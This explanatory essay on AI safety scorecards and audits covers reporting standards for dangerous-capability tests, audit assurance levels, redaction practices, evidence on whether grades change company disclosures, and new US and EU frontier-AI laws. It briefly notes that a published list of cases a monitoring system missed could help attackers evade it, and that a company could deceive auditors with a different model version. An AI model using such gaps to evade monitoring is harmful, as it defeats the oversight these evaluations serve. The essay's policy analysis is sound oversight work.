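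| Group | What STREAM looks for | Alder's report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability that the test measures, the result that would cause concern, a sample question | Trigger of 70%, with no reason for it |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, how the company grades answers | 300 multiple-choice questions |
| Elicitation | Version of the model, active safeguards, tools and prompting | Nothing |
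| Model's performance | Typical scores, number of runs, statistical uncertainty, results under other conditions | One score, 58% |
| Comparison | Human scores and who the people were, or a reason for having none | Nothing |
| Interpretation | How the result led to the conclusion, and what evidence would change it | "Below the trigger" |

Some of these details may look like bookkeeping, but they can change the conclusion. With 300 questions, the usual 95% margin of error around a score of 58% is about 6 points:

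1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 300) ≈ 0.056

The trigger of 70% is well outside that range. If the quiz had only 30 questions, the margin would be about 18 points, and Alder could not rule out that a larger set of similar questions would put the model above its trigger. This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. If the model refused to answer some of them, the true figure could be higher.

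A grader using STREAM could find that a company reported its virology test well and its chemistry test badly. A company-wide scorecard can't show this because it gives one point or one grade for a whole set of tests. The detail also helps the company, which can act more easily on a recommendation to publish a human score for the chemistry test than on a C+. The earlier comparison of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's reports used STREAM, and its results suggest that a company could often improve its report by copying a competitor's.

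STREAM still measures reporting, so Alder would score very well if it filled in every row of the table with false information. A report can also be complete about a test that has little to do with real danger, although the first and last groups make that easier to spot.

### Four levels of auditing

An audit can check whether a company's report is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that public transparency can't do this alone because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential. It proposes that auditors with secure access to non-public information verify companies' safety claims, and defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

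Auditors at the lowest level examine a particular system for a limited time. At higher levels, they see more and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

Suppose again that Alder's system card wrongly describes the version it tested as free of refusal training. Neither a scorecard nor STREAM would catch the mistake, because both start from Alder's description. An auditor who could run that version might notice that it still refused some questions. But if Alder were hiding the problem, it might give the auditor a different version. Catching that would take a higher level of assurance, with records that Alder could not easily change.

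In all four scorecards, "independent review" can describe very different things, and the levels also help to distinguish them. METR's October review relied on a single document from the company, while its November assessment drew on far more. A scorecard that gave both the same tick would lose the most useful information about them. The drawback of a high level is that very few organizations can provide it, and the company has to open its systems to them for a long time.

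### Good and bad reasons to withhold details

Some test details are dangerous to publish. A set of questions about making a virus more transmissible, with expert answers, would help the people the test is meant to guard against. Publishing questions also lets them leak into training data, so the next model can score well from memory. A list of cases a monitoring system missed could show an attacker how to avoid it. That may be a good reason to leave examples out of a public report, even if leaving them out makes the monitoring look better.

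But companies sometimes withhold more than these reasons justify. Alder, for example, had no safety reason to leave its 70% trigger unexplained. OpenAI's entry in the institute's grading sheets shows how much a company can publish safely. One of its tests for GPT-5.5 uses 350 virology questions that the biosecurity group SecureBio keeps private. Another has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and an expert at the 80th percentile scores 36.4%. Readers learn the size of each test and, for the second, a human score to compare with the model's, without seeing anything that would help make a weapon.

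Security precautions can also weaken the test itself. Meta ran sensitive biological tests of Muse Spark on an isolated computer system, where the model had no external tools, so the sheets describe the result as a lower bound. The precaution is sensible, and because Meta disclosed it, readers can allow for the possibility that the model would do better with tools.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The motive could be safety, since faster progress elsewhere might increase the danger, or it could be purely competitive, and outsiders can't tell which. The subject probably affects how much companies redact, since how to speed up AI research is worth far more to a competitor than how a company monitors its agents. In the four-company pilot earlier in 2026,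 METR reported that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Companies have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can mark each redaction and give a reason for it. They can publish the number of questions, the scores and the human comparison while keeping the questions private. They can also let a reviewer see the material they withhold.

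Reviewers can get confidential information without working in a company's offices or on its laptops. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it answered what METR called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the abilities it had measured were not misleading. The answers were still OpenAI's own claims, but a false answer to a reviewer's direct question is riskier for a company than a vague sentence in a system card.

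The main objection to confidential review is that the public must trust the reviewer instead of the company. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that METR's new access raises questions about independent oversight. Reviewers who work alongside a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do, and they may worry about losing access if they are too critical. METR was not paid for its September assessment, which removes payment as a source of pressure but not the worry about losing access.

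METR's record so far is reassuring. It criticized Anthropic's arguments in May and October, and in November it disclosed how much evidence it had to leave out. A second reviewer with the same access would be a better safeguard than a good record, because readers could then see whether two groups reached the same conclusion from evidence that neither could publish.

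## Do the scorecards change what companies disclose?

Scorecard makers want to influence companies as well as describe them. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expect an index to draw attention to what a company withholds, making it easier for journalists, lawmakers, investors and customers to press for more disclosure. They also expect it to set concrete targets and help employees who already favor openness argue for it internally.

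It is hard to test whether scorecards change what companies disclose, because companies rarely explain why they publish something and often have several reasons at once. The best evidence would compare graded companies with similar ones that nobody graded. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from face recognition. In 2017, researchers audited systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that the three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those of the original three in 2017.

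Researchers can't compare graded and ungraded frontier developers, because almost all of them appear in at least one scorecard. They could instead ask the companies. For a 2022 study of an index of internet companies' privacy and free-expression policies, Lauren Kogen interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. Nobody seems to have done the same for the AI scorecards. The remaining evidence is weaker, such as whether a disclosure came soon after a grader asked for it, whether it lasted, and whether it had any downside for the company.

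### What did companies reveal in 2024?

The strongest evidence that scorecards lead companies to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the Stanford index. The 14 companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, for a total of 233 items. Some of it was too thin to earn a point, but without the new information the average score would have been 14.2 points lower, at about 44 instead of 58.

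Most of this information probably came out because the team asked companies for reports, which it had not done in 2023. The team counted information as new if it was not public when the process began. Some companies might have published some of it anyway, but AI21 Labs probably would not have. It released its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, after the team had already graded the model in October 2023.

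Companies seem to have responded more to being asked for information than to having been graded before. The eight companies also graded in the 2023 edition scored only about one point higher in 2024 than the six newcomers. This gap may slightly understate the effect of the earlier grade, because open models tend to score higher and three of the six newcomers had them, compared with three of the eight returning companies.

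The request also affected companies very differently. The team scored AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI on the same models and indicators in both years, so new products can't explain their gains. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. OpenAI's only new disclosure was a clarification about detecting text written by its model.

Some companies told the team they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. The 2025 results fit this explanation, since Wan and colleagues note that the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model has a practical reason to ask about that model, and can switch to a different supplier.

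Relatively little of the new information concerned evaluations. The largest share was about the people who prepare training data, and much of that came from companies clarifying that they hired no outside workers to do this. Computing power and usage policies also accounted for large shares. Bommasani and colleagues don't count evaluations separately, but companies scored lower on evaluating risks than on describing them. Of the 14 companies, 12 earned the point for describing their model's risks, but only five earned it for evaluating unintentional harms such as bias, and four for evaluating intentional ones such as disinformation. Of the eight companies in both editions, only AI21 Labs improved its score on safeguards.

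Evaluating a risk takes more staff and time than describing it. Companies gave several reasons for withholding information, including trade secrets and legal exposure. Some didn't have the information. Others, especially large ones, found it hard to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve a release. An outside request with a deadline could help with approvals, but it won't produce results from a test the company never ran.

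### Did the gains last?

In 2025, the average score fell and far fewer companies agreed to submit a report. In its 2024 report, AI21 Labs had disclosed for the first time the carbon emissions from building its model, but in 2025 it stopped disclosing emissions, as well as the energy and computing power it had used.

Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. They base this on five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), which all scored between 31 and 46. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Companies with similar secrets and legal worries could end up with similar scores even if they ignored the index. Meta wrote its own report and still lost 29 points in a year, which doesn't look like a determined effort to protect its position. xAI sent no report and tied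 for last with 14 points, so at least one frontier developer was willing to accept a very low score.

### Who answers the Future of Life Institute's survey?

The AI Safety Index survey gives a longer record of companies' willingness to cooperate. A dash means the edition did not cover the company.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
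| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Only pointed to public sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only pointed to public sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Only pointed to public sources | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |
| Total | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

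In the institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming called the five responses a "win for transparency." Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new to the survey, although the announcement can be read as saying that all five companies were. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Meta was then the only American company that had not answered the survey. It answered for the next edition, but xAI stopped responding.

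The grade itself put little pressure on companies to respond. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lowered a company's grade in the transparency domain by one step if it didn't engage with the first survey. A step is worth about 0.3 points in one of six domains, or 0.05 points overall. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all did not engage and took that deduction. The survey was also cut from 85 questions in 2024 to 35 in 2026, so the higher response rate may be partly because it takes less work.

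Some early answers contained very little information. When asked in 2024 about an internal audit team, xAI's respondent wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings." xAI also said it had no safety team yet but was starting interviews. The panel gave xAI an F for Risk Assessment and a C for transparency, which tied with Zhipu AI for the best transparency grade. Anthropic got a D+ for transparency and would have had only a C- without a penalty.

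The 2026 answers contain much more about testing. The institute learned from them that OpenAI's external tests ended only after broad internal use had begun, and that Google DeepMind pays its outside testers. These answers are the best example of a scorecard getting new information about evaluations from a frontier developer. The staff had asked specific questions about access, payment and timing, which a company could hardly answer by referring to a general statement about safety.

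### How have companies responded to their grades?

Companies have said little in public about their grades, and most of it isn't about testing. IBM advertised its 95 points, and Mistral complained to Axios about the treatment of open models. OpenAI declined to support the first AI Safety Index but answered the survey for the second. Several companies asked the Stanford index team to mark some indicators "not applicable" because of their business model, but the scoring rules did not allow this. Aleph Alpha explained in its report that it could not share training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

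Tegmark cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement. But companies also respond to other kinds of pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed restrictive terms that kept people from criticizing the company.

xAI showed the clearest improvement in reporting on tests, but this is just as hard to attribute to the scorecards. In 2024 SaferAI rated the company last, and the institute's reviewers found that it had published no substantive evaluations before release. xAI mentioned an upcoming safety framework in its survey answers and published a draft in February 2025. By late August it had also published results of dangerous-capability evaluations.

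The scorecards may have helped, but xAI had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, with a deadline of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its first framework that month, so the deadline explains the timing better than the grades do. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, it already had poor ratings from both SaferAI and the institute.

### What happened when an agency rated polluters?

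Research on other industries can use far more companies. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms with environmental ratings from KLD, an agency whose ratings helped investors choose "socially responsible" companies. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to benefit them. To separate the effect of a rating from other causes, they used an expansion of KLD's coverage that gave many firms a rating for reasons unrelated to their recent actions.

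Firms with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms. The effect was strongest in highly regulated industries and among firms with cheap ways to improve.

A good rating may have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of the same agency's first ratings in the early 1990s. Companies the agency rated as generous later cut their charitable giving by about 25%.

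The Stanford scores show a similar pattern. Among the six companies in all three editions, the two lowest scorers in 2023, Amazon and AI21 Labs, had gained 27 and 41 points by 2025. The two highest, Meta and OpenAI, had lost 23 and 13 points. But extreme scores often move toward the middle by chance, and the indicators changed between editions, so this is only weak evidence that the scorecards affect what companies disclose.

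The pollution study is most useful here for predicting how cost affects a company's response to a bad grade. It suggests that a bad grade can get a company to publish a missing policy or a table of results it already has, but is much less likely to get it to run a human uplift trial. Companies' disclosures in 2024 fit that prediction.

Chatterji and Toffel's main result is harder to apply to AI companies. They could check whether pollution fell, because firms had to report their emissions to the government. An AI company's disclosure score may rise without any improvement in its tests. Investors also used KLD's ratings to decide which shares to buy or avoid, whereas there is no sign that a D from the Future of Life Institute costs a company much money.

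### What do the new laws require?

Unlike a scorecard, a government can fine a company for failing to disclose information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act is also binding, although the Code of Practice that accompanies it is voluntary.

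| | Status in early December 2026 | What the company publishes | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety framework; for each new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | No audit; company must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | No audit |
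| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; the European Commission gained power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026 | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risks; full versions go to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; audits start in 2028 | Safety framework; summary and redacted copy of each audit report | Annual independent audit |

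*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The law still goes further than any scorecard in one respect, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the bill passed the legislature with broad support. Under the law, an auditor checks once a year whether the company has met its legal obligations. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) overstates this by describing the law as forcing companies to prove that their systems are safe before the public can use them. California has since created a scheme to certify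 independent AI auditors, but according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, it does not yet require any audits, and the state has until January 1, 2029 to get its registry of auditors fully running.

The scorecards may have influenced some of these rules. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on the Stanford index for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. In California, the link is Rishi Bommasani, who helped create the Stanford index and was a lead writer of a report by an expert group that the governor had convened. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits SB 53's disclosure rules to that group's recommendations. If the index contributed to a law that applies to every large developer, that could matter more than all the points companies gained in 2024.

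### Better evidence or the legal minimum?

The laws should make a blank easier to interpret. If Alder were a large developer covered by SB 53 and said nothing about outside evaluators when it released a new model, it would risk a fine. Graders could therefore expect at least a sentence on the subject, and a false statement would be risky too. Alder also couldn't stop cooperating after a bad grade, as it could with a survey.

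But graders may get no more than a sentence under SB 53. Alder could report that it had tested for biological risks, found them acceptable and let one security firm try the model. This might well satisfy a requirement for a summary, though it leaves out the elicitation, the human comparison and the reason for the 70% trigger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and lists the level of detail in frameworks among the questions California still has to settle. The law's usefulness to graders will depend heavily on how California settles that question.

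The threat of fines could also make frameworks vaguer. A company can be fined for skipping a human uplift trial that it promised to run before every major release, so it is much safer promising only to "consider" one. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks grew longer and commitments grew weaker as American and European deadlines approached. We would expect this if companies were writing for compliance, though competition could also explain the weaker commitments.

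Some of the best information will go only to governments. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which none of the four scorecards grades. The public doesn't see these summaries or the full model reports that the EU's AI Office receives. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed public reporting by 13 organizations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly move disclosure out of public view. This may help regulators ask better questions, but it gives outside graders no new information.

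The laws also change what a scorecard is useful for. In the Summer 2026 edition, the institute showed its reviewers the legal provisions relevant to each domain, but told them to treat these as background rather than as a grading standard. That was sensible, because a scorecard that gave full marks for compliance would soon stop distinguishing between the large American developers. Graders can add more by asking for information the law doesn't require, as the institute did when it asked how long testers had access to a model and who paid them.
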